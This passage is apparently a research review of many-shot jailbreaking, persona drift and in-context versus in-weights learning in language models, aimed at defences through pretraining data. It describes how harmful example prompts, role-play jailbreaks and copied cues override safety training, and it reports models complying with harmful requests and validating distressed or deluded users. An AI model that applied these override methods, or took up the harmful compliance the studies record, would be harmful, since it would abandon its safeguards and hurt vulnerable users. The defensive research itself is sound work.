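However, these results cover a fairly easy case. Most of the tests used yes-or-no answers, every example in a persona prompt pointed the same way, and the researchers fitted the equation to averages over many prompts. Very strong steering also broke the pattern and pushed the answers towards chance. A good fit under these conditions doesn't show that in-context examples override a refusal to help with a weapon in the same way.

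### What do the examples count as evidence for?

A prompt full of harmful answers could teach a model that the assistant always complies, or something narrower, such as that this assistant answers harmful questions. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) separated these possibilities by mixing examples of the assistant helpfully answering harmful requests with examples of it helpfully answering harmless ones, then testing four open models on 1,404 harmful requests.

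When the total number of examples was held fixed, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B. GPT-OSS-20B resisted nearly everything but still showed small differences, particularly in long prompts. If the examples taught general compliance, swapping harmless ones for harmful ones would have made no difference.

Dai and Patel next held the number of harmful examples fixed and added harmless ones. This reduced harmful compliance on Llama and Gemma, had no detectable effect on OLMo and slightly increased compliance on GPT-OSS. For Llama and Gemma, a polite answer to an ordinary question apparently counts as evidence for the ordinary Assistant, with a likelihood ratio below 1. The harmless examples reduced compliance in these two models even when placed at the start of the prompt, furthest from the final request.

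The OLMo results also suggest that post-training can change how a model interprets its context as well as its prior. After SFT, harmless examples made OLMo more likely to comply with a harmful request, but after DPO they no longer did. Preference training had apparently changed what a harmless example implied. However, the results cover only one family of models, and the comparison doesn't isolate the ratio for harmful examples, which matters more.

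The order of the examples also matters, which contradicts the simplest Bayesian model. In that model, each example multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio, so shuffling the examples would change nothing. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples in different orders. Compliance was higher when the harmful ones came last than when they came first, by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. Recent text evidently counts for more, as Chen and colleagues' results also suggested.

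Models can also copy one feature of the examples without copying another. When every example reply began with "Answer:", Llama copied that opening in 87 percent of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied an opening when it refused. Models like Llama seem to handle the format of the examples somewhat separately from the conduct they show, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to weaken one kind of copying without losing the other.

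### Documents in which misbehaviour ends

A developer might try to weaken the model's tendency to infer future conduct from past conduct by adding documents in which a character behaves badly and then recovers. In one such document, an assistant might answer several harmful requests and then refuse the next. How much this would help depends on what the model learns about recovery. The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result.

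Suppose that each character has its own recovery rate, which is the chance that its next reply will be a good one after a bad one. The model doesn't know the rate for the character in front of it, but has learned from pretraining how the rates vary. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe this. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b), and larger values of a and b mean that characters differ less. After n bad replies in a row, the chance of recovery on the next reply is:

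a / (a + b + n)

In every row of the table below, characters recover 90 percent of the time on average. The standard deviation of their recovery rates is about 9 percentage points under Beta(9, 1), 3 under Beta(90, 10) and 1 under Beta(900, 100).

| What the model has learned | Recovery after 0 bad replies | After 16 | After 256 | After 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 35% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
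| Beta(90, 10) | 90% | 78% | 25% | 2.1% |
| Beta(900, 100) | 90% | 89% | 72% | 18% |
| Recovery follows a cue absent from the examples | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Adding recovery stories to the pretraining data won't stop the override if the characters vary a lot in how likely they are to recover. A run of 256 bad replies then leads the model to predict one of the rare characters that don't recover. Making recovery more uniform across documents slows the override considerably but doesn't stop it, because the chance of recovery still falls towards zero as the prompt grows.

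Only the change in the last row stops the override from growing. Suppose that characters in the training data recover from bad behavior 90 percent of the time after a particular cue, such as a marker that the developer's software inserts before a reply, regardless of how they behaved before. A prompt full of bad replies without the cue then contains no evidence about what happens after the cue. When the software adds the cue before the real reply, the chance of recovery is still 90 percent.

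An attacker who can write the cue can put it in every example and follow it with more misbehaviour, so the cue becomes evidence like any other text in the prompt. The cue would therefore have to be something users can't type. The model would also have to learn that recovery after the cue doesn't depend on earlier behaviour, and nobody has shown that pretraining on such documents would teach this. A real model might instead learn something vaguer, such as that assistants are unreliable.

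Inoculation prompting, which Marks and colleagues discuss, is a related trick that does work in fine-tuning. Developers train a model on insecure code but change the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for it. The model then doesn't become broadly malicious, because writing the code is no longer evidence of anything bad about the character who wrote it. In Bayesian terms, the new prompt moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. The trick changes what a model learns in its weights, so it's only an analogy for what a model infers from a prompt, but it shows that the same bad reply can be much weaker evidence in a different setting.

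### Does a theorem rule the proposal out?

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will make a model misbehave, however rarely it does so by default. This seems at first to rule out a fix based on training data.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of a bad component, with weight w, and a good component, with weight 1 − w. Every sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes four assumptions:

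- The weight w is greater than zero.
- The components stay distinguishable. On text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence raises the log odds of that component by more than β on average, however long the text already is.
- The bad component stays bad. Its average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The attacker can use any text, at any length the proof requires.

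For any small margin ε, some prompt of (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences then brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The proof generalizes the arithmetic of the 23 examples. If text from the bad component gains more than β per sentence on average, at least one text of n sentences must gain more than βn. Once that gain is well above ln(1/w), the bad component dominates the model's behavior.

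Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/w) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Llama models on mild behaviours such as disagreeableness. With ε at 0.1, the formula predicts misbehaviour after a prompt of roughly two to seven sentences. In their tests, the chat version of Llama 2 13B started to misbehave after about three. The exact values are uncertain because the researchers couldn't extract the model's real components and used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in place of the bad one.

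The estimate of β for the base model was about a fifth as large. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. As with the well-behaved Assistant, each bad reply then becomes stronger evidence that someone else is speaking. The conjecture also fits poorly with Arora and colleagues' conclusion that tuning mainly lowers the prior.

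The theorem is a strong argument against relying on a small w. Training can make bad behaviour rarer, but it's hard to see how it could remove every trace, and the prompt length that guarantees an override grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The limit on prompt length doesn't help much either. A window of 65,000 tokens holds about 3,250 sentences of 20 tokens each. With ln(1/w) at 18 and ε at 0.1, β would have to fall below about 0.007, roughly 1/750 of the lowest estimate, for the guaranteed prompt to be too long. Shorter prompts might also work, since the theorem gives only a sufficient length.

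The assumption of lasting distinguishability is a more promising one to change. Wolf and colleagues show that their argument still holds if the evidence per sentence shrinks as the prompt grows, provided that it shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If it shrinks faster than 1/n, the total evidence stays finite, and a small enough w would keep the bad component from ever taking over. At exactly 1/n, the total still grows without limit, but only logarithmically. A developer who wanted to stop the override through pretraining data would therefore aim to make the evidence from the nth example fall faster than 1/n. No experiment so far has come close to this, and Bigelow and colleagues' discounted evidence also grows without limit.

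Recovery documents undermine the assumption that the bad component stays bad. If even the worst characters in the training data stop misbehaving when a certain cue appears, the theorem doesn't apply to them. But a model trained on trillions of tokens will probably give some small weight to characters who ignore the cue, and the theorem still applies to those characters if they remain distinguishable. The attacker then needs text that singles them out, and the obvious choice is a series of examples in which the misbehaviour continues after the cue appears.

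The theorem assumes that the attacker can use any prompt. That assumption fails if only the developer's software can produce the cue, so the theorem doesn't rule out the proposal. The theorem also covers the worst possible prompt, and a developer could make ordinary many-shot prompts much less effective even if some cleverer prompt still worked.

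## Is persona drift in long conversations the same effect?

Persona drift in long conversations is only partly the same effect as many-shot override. Many-shot override gets stronger as the prompt includes more examples of misbehaviour, and a few kinds of persona drift work the same way. But most of the drift that researchers have measured either appears early and levels off, or depends on what the user has just said.

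Researchers also use "persona drift" for two opposite changes. A model can drift from the character its developer trained, which may lead it to act against its trained values. It can also drift from a character assigned by a system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. A model that drops an assigned character often returns to its trained one. This is the reverse of an in-context override, because the model's weights then affect its behavior more than the prompt does.

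### Drift away from a system prompt

The early evidence concerns behaviour assigned by a prompt. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the incoming message with a set question and scored the answer with a short program. For the French instruction, the program estimated how likely the answer was to be in French.

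In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its own system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's system prompt. It had seen only the replies that prompt produced, so it was apparently picking up the other speaker's habits from context.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to the system prompt was fading. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among all earlier tokens, so the system prompt's share can shrink as the conversation grows. In one head of a smaller Llama 2 model, that share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. They acknowledge that this shows only that fading attention and drift occur together.

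They also tried to reverse the fading. Their method, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Split-softmax reduced the drift but somewhat lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before user messages also worked, and did better late in the conversation. But extra attention to an instruction would probably help regardless of why the model had neglected it.

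Those models are old, but *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later studies in which models followed instructions less well as conversations got longer. In one of these studies, the models eventually returned to their default behaviour.

A more recent case shows how easily people can blame the length of a conversation for persona drift that has another cause. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, started to refer to Paul as someone else and said that it couldn't message its user. It had been receiving "heartbeats", automatic messages that tell an agent to check for things to do. The obvious guess was that the repeated heartbeats had weakened the persona.

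Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, tested that guess and found it was wrong. With the persona in the system prompt on every turn, the agent failed in none of 46 tests, including an exact replay of the incident. The real cause was a software fault. The program sent the persona on the first turn only, so later turns had the conversation history but not the instruction to be Paul. Reproducing the fault caused failures in 37 of 40 sessions, and the number of heartbeats made no clear difference:

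| Heartbeats before the test | Sessions that failed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 7 of 10 |
| 15 | 10 of 10 |

When a rich conversation with a person replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 sessions failed, even without the persona in the system prompt. Fraile Navarro also tried restoring the prompt in ten sessions, and this repaired all of them. Some agents without the prompt seemed to recover when the user contradicted them, but when asked who they were, only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, and most of the rest said they were Claude. Fifteen short exchanges on one model can't rule out slow fading over hundreds of turns, but here the trained identity remained when the instruction disappeared.

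### Drift away from the trained Assistant

Lu and colleagues studied the other movement, in which a model drifts away from its trained character. They needed a way to measure how far each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) had drifted.

The researchers listed 275 roles, such as reviewer and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. They asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second model removed the answers in which the first hadn't really played the role. The researchers then averaged the first model's internal activations over the remaining answers for each role, and over a set of answers it gave as the ordinary Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the Assistant's average minus the mean of the role averages. Projecting a reply's activations onto this direction measures how Assistant-like the model is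 at that point.

A separate analysis suggests that the axis isn't just an artefact of this subtraction. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gave a similar main direction when applied to the roles alone, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other.

Lu and colleagues had a frontier model play the user and gave the tested model no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The models stayed within the Assistant's normal range in coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three models with each of the three simulated users.

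A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message, so the drift didn't build up the way many-shot override does. The content of each user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience pulled it away. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly, since it shapes what the user says next.

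Moving away from the Assistant isn't harmful in itself. One test gave Qwen a role in the first turn and a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often Qwen complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful responses.

Some individual conversations were much worse than this suggests. Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that the model was waking up, even after the user mentioned their family was worried. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

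The researchers' remedy, activation capping, stops a model's activations from going too far in the non-Assistant direction:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

In the formula, h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on that axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is 3 and τ is 5, the formula adds two units of v. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role data, which was about the Assistant's average. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

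They tested the cap on jailbreaks that tell a model to play someone who would comply. Without the cap, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on Qwen and Llama, with no loss on four tests of ability. At those starting rates, the attacks would still succeed perhaps a quarter to a third of the time. The evidence on drift itself is a handful of replayed conversations, in which the capped models encouraged users to seek support from other people and recognised signs of distress.

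### Drift in long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short for a coding agent, which may work for hours. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits and runs code. They used one session of 1,242 user turns to test 23 models from ten organisations. At 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later measurements.

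Another model scored the answers from 3, for a typical cautious assistant, to 0, for one that had dropped that manner. The drift score is the difference between scores after the real session and scores after meaningless filler of the same length. Of the 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 barely drifted. These figures are from five questions about the model's work as a coder. Nearly every model drifted less on a broader set of 25 questions.

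Most of the drift was present by the first measurement, and it declined slightly afterwards. Unrelated and shuffled sessions caused about as much drift as the original session. Compaction, in which the software replaces old parts of a conversation with a summary, didn't reset the drift. The average change over 169 compactions was −0.03 points.

A single reminder of about 78 tokens did seem to reset the drift, restoring scores almost to the maximum on nearly every model. But the reminder included an explicit statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, so it's unsurprising that the model stopped expressing them. It also included an example of a correctly formatted command. On other formatting tasks, a reminder with the same structure and no mention of the persona worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder is a general reset rather than a fix specific to drift.

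It's also debatable how much of this drift is worrying. A model that says it likes Python hasn't abandoned its values, and the models still identified themselves correctly. The average drift over all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points for one recent model, and judges from different companies disagreed about whether it was above zero. The 23 models were also reading a session written by Claude, so some may have copied Claude's style. Newer models don't reliably drift less. An extension in September 2026 found a drift of 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

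### Bad examples that change unrelated answers

In-context emergent misalignment is closer to many-shot jailbreaking. Emergent misalignment originally meant that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) found that examples in a prompt can have the same effect. With 16 narrow examples, models from the Gemini, Kimi, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions between 1 and 24 percent of the time. Two examples were sometimes enough, and larger models were usually more susceptible.

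How the prompt presents examples can matter more than what they contain. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of eight pieces of reckless financial advice in two formats. In one, each piece was an assistant's reply to a user, and the prompt ended with a space for the next reply. In the other, the same advice appeared as extracts from documents. The model then answered 64 general questions. It gave misaligned answers 30.6 percent of the time after the replies and 0.6 percent after the documents. For reckless advice about extreme sports, the figures were 32.3 and 0.8 percent. Human raters who didn't know which version they were reading found a similar gap.

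In further variations, calling the question-and-answer pairs negative examples reduced the effect to zero. Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents raised it from zero to 68 percent, but the same request after safe advice did not raise it. So the prompt has to contain bad behaviour and present it as something to continue.

The effect varied greatly between models. When the financial examples were presented as replies, Liu and colleagues measured misaligned answer rates of 10.9 percent for Grok 4.1 and 1.6 percent for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers per condition, the test could easily have missed a rate of a few percent.

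Gemini's answers didn't become clearly more misaligned when the prompt included more than four examples. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned when the prompt presented the examples as replies.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| False beliefs | 3.3 | 16.1 | 14.3 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

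The financial curve fell as the prompt grew, the opposite of many-shot jailbreaking, and refusals became more common. This may be because a long run of reckless advice is easier to recognise as an attack. But each row uses only one set of examples, so the particular examples added at each step could also explain the decline.

### Three explanations compared

Researchers have offered three main explanations for drift. They aren't exclusive, but they make different predictions.

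| Explanation | What should increase drift | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation is evidence about who is speaking | More text that fits another character | Text that fits the Assistant |
| Attention to early instructions fades | More text of any kind after the instruction | Repeating the instruction |
| Post-training contained too few long conversations | Conversations longer than those in training, or unlike them | Training on such conversations |

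The account that best matches many-shot override is that the examples give the model evidence about who is speaking. Its clearest support comes from an experiment with harmless facts. Berczi, Kim and colleagues filled a prompt with biographical questions about Hitler and first-person answers, none of which named him or mentioned politics. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time. The rate rose along an S-shaped curve that fitted the equation for belief shifts from Bigelow and colleagues. As the model adopted the identity, its score for aligned answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74. Mixing in answers typical of an AI assistant slowed the change.

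Other results also fit this account, including Llama 2's adoption of its partner's instructions and Ding and colleagues' finding that real sessions cause drift while filler doesn't. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns. Copies of the same model settled into a recognisable style of their own, and different models shifted towards each other's styles, though unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed.

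The framing study fits less well. Bad advice quoted from a document is weak evidence about the assistant. But when Liu and colleagues put the same advice into the assistant's own earlier turns in a real chat, misalignment stayed between 0 and 4.8 percent unless the user asked the model to continue the pattern. If these models were simply inferring their character from what they had said before, those turns should have been the best evidence. Perhaps post-training has taught them to treat earlier turns as a record of what happened, with little bearing on how they should behave next.

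Fading attention can't explain most drift away from the trained Assistant. Lu and colleagues ran their conversations without a system prompt, so there was no early instruction for the model to attend to less over time. It also doesn't explain why coding conversations of the same length stayed stable. Fading attention remains a reasonable explanation for lapses in following a system prompt, where Li and colleagues found that increasing attention to the prompt helped.

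The same team also blamed training, which at the time consisted mostly of continuing text and single exchanges. Two papers offer some support for this. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that image-and-text models with safety training on single exchanges looked very safe in single-turn tests but failed badly over several turns. Training on multi-turn conversations improved both results. *TurnWise* (2026) describes adding 10,000 multi-turn conversations to the preference training of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The model's score rose on both single-turn and multi-turn tests, and the gap between them narrowed from 5.4 to 4.7 points. This gain is modest, and the tests measured the quality of answers, not the stability of a persona.

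Developers have also started to fill this gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated conversations of up to 32 turns, and on other tasks with inputs of up to 200,000 tokens. If other developers do the same, an overall shortage of long conversations should matter less, but a shortage of particular kinds could still matter. For example, post-training data with plenty of coding help and few conversations with people in despair would fit the results on the Assistant Axis, but nobody has compared the training data with the drift.

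### Which kinds of drift could pretraining data reach?

Drift that works by accumulating evidence is the most plausible kind to limit by changing pretraining data, since it resembles many-shot override. Berczi and colleagues found that this drift depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Facts about Hitler, the Terminator and American presidents could all bring out a persona, but up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds could not, apparently because they don't point to any well-known character. If pretraining determines which characters a prompt can bring out, it might also determine how much evidence that takes. The statistic to adjust would then be how consistent characters are within a document.

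The same experiments give some support to the idea of a protected cue, after which the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what came before. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona only when a prompt contained certain tags. Examples of ordinary assistant behaviour inside the tags cut the persona's rate from 60 percent to 0, but with the same examples outside the tags, the rate rose to 72 percent. The model had therefore learned to keep evidence from one setting from affecting its behaviour in the other. The experiment only involved fine-tuning one model, and the protected persona was a bad one, but a developer would want the same separation for a good persona. The result also supports the need for a cue that users can't type.

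Drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations is harder to limit by changing data statistics, because it depends mainly on the latest message. Reducing the weight of repeated examples would leave most of it in place. What pretraining teaches about such conversations may matter more. Lu and colleagues found that the axis originates partly in base models. Steering these models towards the Assistant produced more descriptions of therapists and consultants and fewer of people with a spiritual purpose. A developer could try to change those associations, but that means changing what the documents are about, as Marks and colleagues suggest.

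A model that relied more on its weights might also follow system prompts less well. Paul's persona existed only in the prompt, and the model reverted to the Claude persona as soon as the prompt was missing. Pretraining that strengthened the trained character against everything in the context would make assigned personas harder to maintain, including those developers and users want.

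## Which properties of training data make a model learn from its context?

Transformers learn more from their context when the training data contains many different items, each rare overall but clustered where it appears. They rely more on their weights when a few items dominate the data, or when training lasts long enough for them to memorise the rest. Most of the evidence comes from very small models, many of which classify pictures of handwritten letters. Some of these models still used the context after they had memorised their training data, so context could still override the trained values of a model that relies on its weights.

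### Training on handwritten characters

Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. They treated each character as a class and labeled it with a number. A training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query. The transformer had to predict the query's label.

In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, which forced the model to read them from the context. Chan and colleagues kept each character's label the same throughout training, so the model could also memorise it.

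In a bursty sequence, the query's class appeared three times among the eight context images. Another class also appeared three times, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. It could either copy the label from a matching image or recall it from earlier sequences. In the remaining sequences, all the images were random, so the query's class was rarely in the context and the model had to rely on memory.

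The team tested the two kinds of learning separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four images each of two characters it had never seen, randomly labeled 0 and 1, and asked it to label another image of one of them. Random guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used characters from training with their usual labels but left the query's class out of the context. Random guessing would be right about once in 1,600 times.

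A higher share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. The team then fixed that share at 90 percent and changed other properties of the data:

- Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Rotating and flipping the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened both effects, although some characters look the same when flipped, so this also gave some images more than one label.
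- Giving each class several possible labels improved in-context learning. The label stayed the same within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a document.
- Increasing the variation within each class improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. The least varied data repeated a single image of each character, and the most varied used all 20 drawings.

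The effect of variation surprised the team, because varied drawings make the task harder. Apparently they hinder memorising more than they hinder copying. The model with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly even after seeing each class the same number of times, so the effect of extra classes isn't only that each one appears less often.

In-context learning appeared only when the training data was bursty and had many classes, and only when the model was a transformer. Two older kinds of network, trained on the same data and with the same number of parameters, never learned from context.

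These tests show whether a model can follow its context, but not whether it would do so when the context conflicts with a strong memory, as in an override. The main in-context test used unfamiliar characters, which the model had no memory of. The team found similar results with familiar characters, but they still compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, which excluded the memorised label. The training sequences contained no conflicts between context and memory either, unlike the self-contradicting documents that Kim and colleagues studied in 2026.

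### Common and rare items in one model

In the experiments so far, models that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. Large language models do both, and Chan and colleagues suspected this was because some words are far more common than others. They trained models on 12,800 classes whose frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, and varied its exponent.

When all classes were equally common, the model learned only from context. As the Zipf exponent rose, in-context learning declined and the model memorised more of the ten most common classes. Near an exponent of 1, it learned well from context and also memorised the common classes well. The frequencies in the table, calculated by applying the Zipf formula to 12,800 classes, suggest why.

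| Zipf exponent | Share of images from the ten most common classes | Frequency of the class at rank 1,000 | What the model relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 12,800 | Context |
| 1 | 29% | 1 in 10,000 | Weights for common classes, context for others |
| 2 | 94% | 1 in 1.6 million | Mainly weights |

At a Zipf exponent of 1, the common classes appear often enough to memorise, while a class at rank 1,000 appears about as often as it would if all classes were equally common. At an exponent of 2, the rare classes almost never appear, so the model gains little from learning to use the context. The model did not memorise the rare classes at any exponent.

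Natural languages also have an exponent near 1, so the result is an appealing explanation of how language models do both. Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained, so the match could be a coincidence.

In probably the most encouraging of the 2022 results for the pretraining proposal, a single model relied on its weights for common items and on its context for rare ones. A developer would want refusals to depend on the weights, like the common items, and the meanings of words a user redefines to depend on the context, like the rare ones.

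### Why memory takes over for common items

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the division with a simple model that has two predictors and a gate:

f(x) = α(x) · g(x) + (1 − α(x)) · h(x)

Here g predicts the label of x from memory, h predicts it from the context, and the gate α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to memory for that input.

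The memory predictor's avoidable error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N after N exposures to an item. The context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to images that resemble the query. It can't give the other images zero weight, so they leave an error that more training won't remove.

Suppose there are ten possible labels and eight context images, three of them from the query's class. With the paper's illustrative settings, an image that looks nothing like the query gets about 14 percent of the weight of a perfect match, so the context predictor can give the correct label a probability of at most 82 percent. The memory predictor gives it a probability of (N + 0.5)/(N + 5).

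| Sightings of the item | Correct label from memory | Correct label from context, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 82% |
| 5 | 55% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 96% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 82% |

Memory overtakes context once the model has seen an item about 20 times. Chan, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-based training can learn a gate that chooses between the two, because each new training example shows which one predicts better on that input.

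They conclude that whether a model learns from context depends on how easily it can memorise an item, which frequency only partly determines. In their experiments with two-layer transformers, adding enough noise to the inputs made memorising so hard that the models kept learning from context at every dataset size. This fits the earlier result on varied drawings.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found another reason for the trade-off. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit only to the extent that doing so would reduce the model's errors. Once the model can answer from memory, copying from the context would correct fewer errors, so the copying circuit gets a weaker training signal. They analysed a two-layer transformer that completes pairs of tokens. With a fully developed memory, the signal that reaches its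 induction head is approximately this fraction of what it would otherwise be:

r + (1 − r)v

Here r is the share of tokens too rare to memorise, and v is how often a common token has a partner other than its usual one. If r is 10 percent and v is 5 percent, the induction head gets 14.5 percent of the original signal. Musat and colleagues also show that burstiness multiplies the signal. If the relevant pair appears twice in a long context instead of once, the signal roughly doubles.

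A weaker signal delays the induction head but doesn't necessarily prevent it from forming. The formula reaches zero only if the data contains no rare tokens and no unusual pairs, a condition no collection of ordinary text could meet.

The gate in the 2025 theory works separately on each input, so a model could rely on its memory for refusals and on its context for everything else. The 2026 theory instead describes one copying circuit that learns from all the data. Perfectly consistent documents about refusals would provide no signal for copying, but novels, code and news would still strengthen the same induction heads. For the proposal to work, a language model would therefore need something like a gate for refusals, and neither theory shows that training would produce one for such a broad category.

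There is a little evidence from a real language model. Chan, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people lived. Before fine-tuning, when told in the prompt that one of these people lived in the invented city of Kjheergg, the model always answered "Kjheergg". Afterwards, it sometimes answered with the memorised city instead, and even when it didn't, it gave that city a higher probability than before. Memorising the facts therefore weakened the prompt's influence, though the experiment covered only eight facts and used fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

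### How longer training changes the balance

Training length matters as well as data. The main 2022 experiments stopped after about 500,000 training steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran most of theirs for up to 50 million. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while the model's error on the training data kept falling.

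Every training sequence in these runs was bursty, so the context always contained the answer and the model never had to memorise anything. The 2025 theory partly explains why copying from the context faded anyway. With enough training, even rare items become familiar, and memory becomes the better predictor for them too. The theory leaves open why copying should fade when copying and memory could both, in principle, be perfect.

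The properties that encourage in-context learning don't all make it last. Training on more classes or on more drawings of each class raised the peak of in-context learning, but more classes slowed its later decline while more drawings made the decline steeper. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and at an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared.

Wider models kept their in-context learning for longer, perhaps because the two kinds of circuit had more room, while deeper models showed no consistent difference. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to stop the decline in in-context learning completely over the training lengths tested. However, those models learned little or nothing in their weights. Penalising the layers that probably store memorised labels helped, but penalising only the attention layers didn't.

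A developer who wanted a model to rely on its weights could therefore train for longer, repeat documents more often or regularise less. Developers can also control the balance between weights and context through weight forgetting, which erases some of what the model has stored during training. But these methods affect all learning from context. The models in the 2023 study stopped learning from context in general, and a language model that did so couldn't follow a user's format or use the facts in a document.

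### Strategies that share parts

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined the internals of smaller models to find out what replaces in-context learning (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They trained two-layer transformers on sequences with only two labelled images and a query.

The models ended up relying on both memory and context. They gave the memorised label only if it appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong image. When the label was absent, they did little better than chance. The team calls this context-constrained in-weights learning.

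To see which strategy the model was using, the researchers swapped the labels of the two context images. Early in training, the model followed its context and gave the query the label beside the matching image, but late in training it gave the label it had memorised. This test puts context and memory in direct conflict, which the 2022 tests did not.

Both strategies depend on the same second layer, which finds a label in the context and copies it to the output. For in-context learning, the first layer's heads attend to the previous token, which links each label to the image before it. As the model came to rely on memory, those heads began to attend to the current token instead, while the second layer hardly changed.

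The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. A model trained on data that could be solved only from context learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the finished second layer from an earlier run. However, the strategies also compete for the first layer. After the memory-based strategy had fully formed on other data, bursty sequences no longer produced any in-context learning. The order of the training data may therefore matter as well as its overall statistics.

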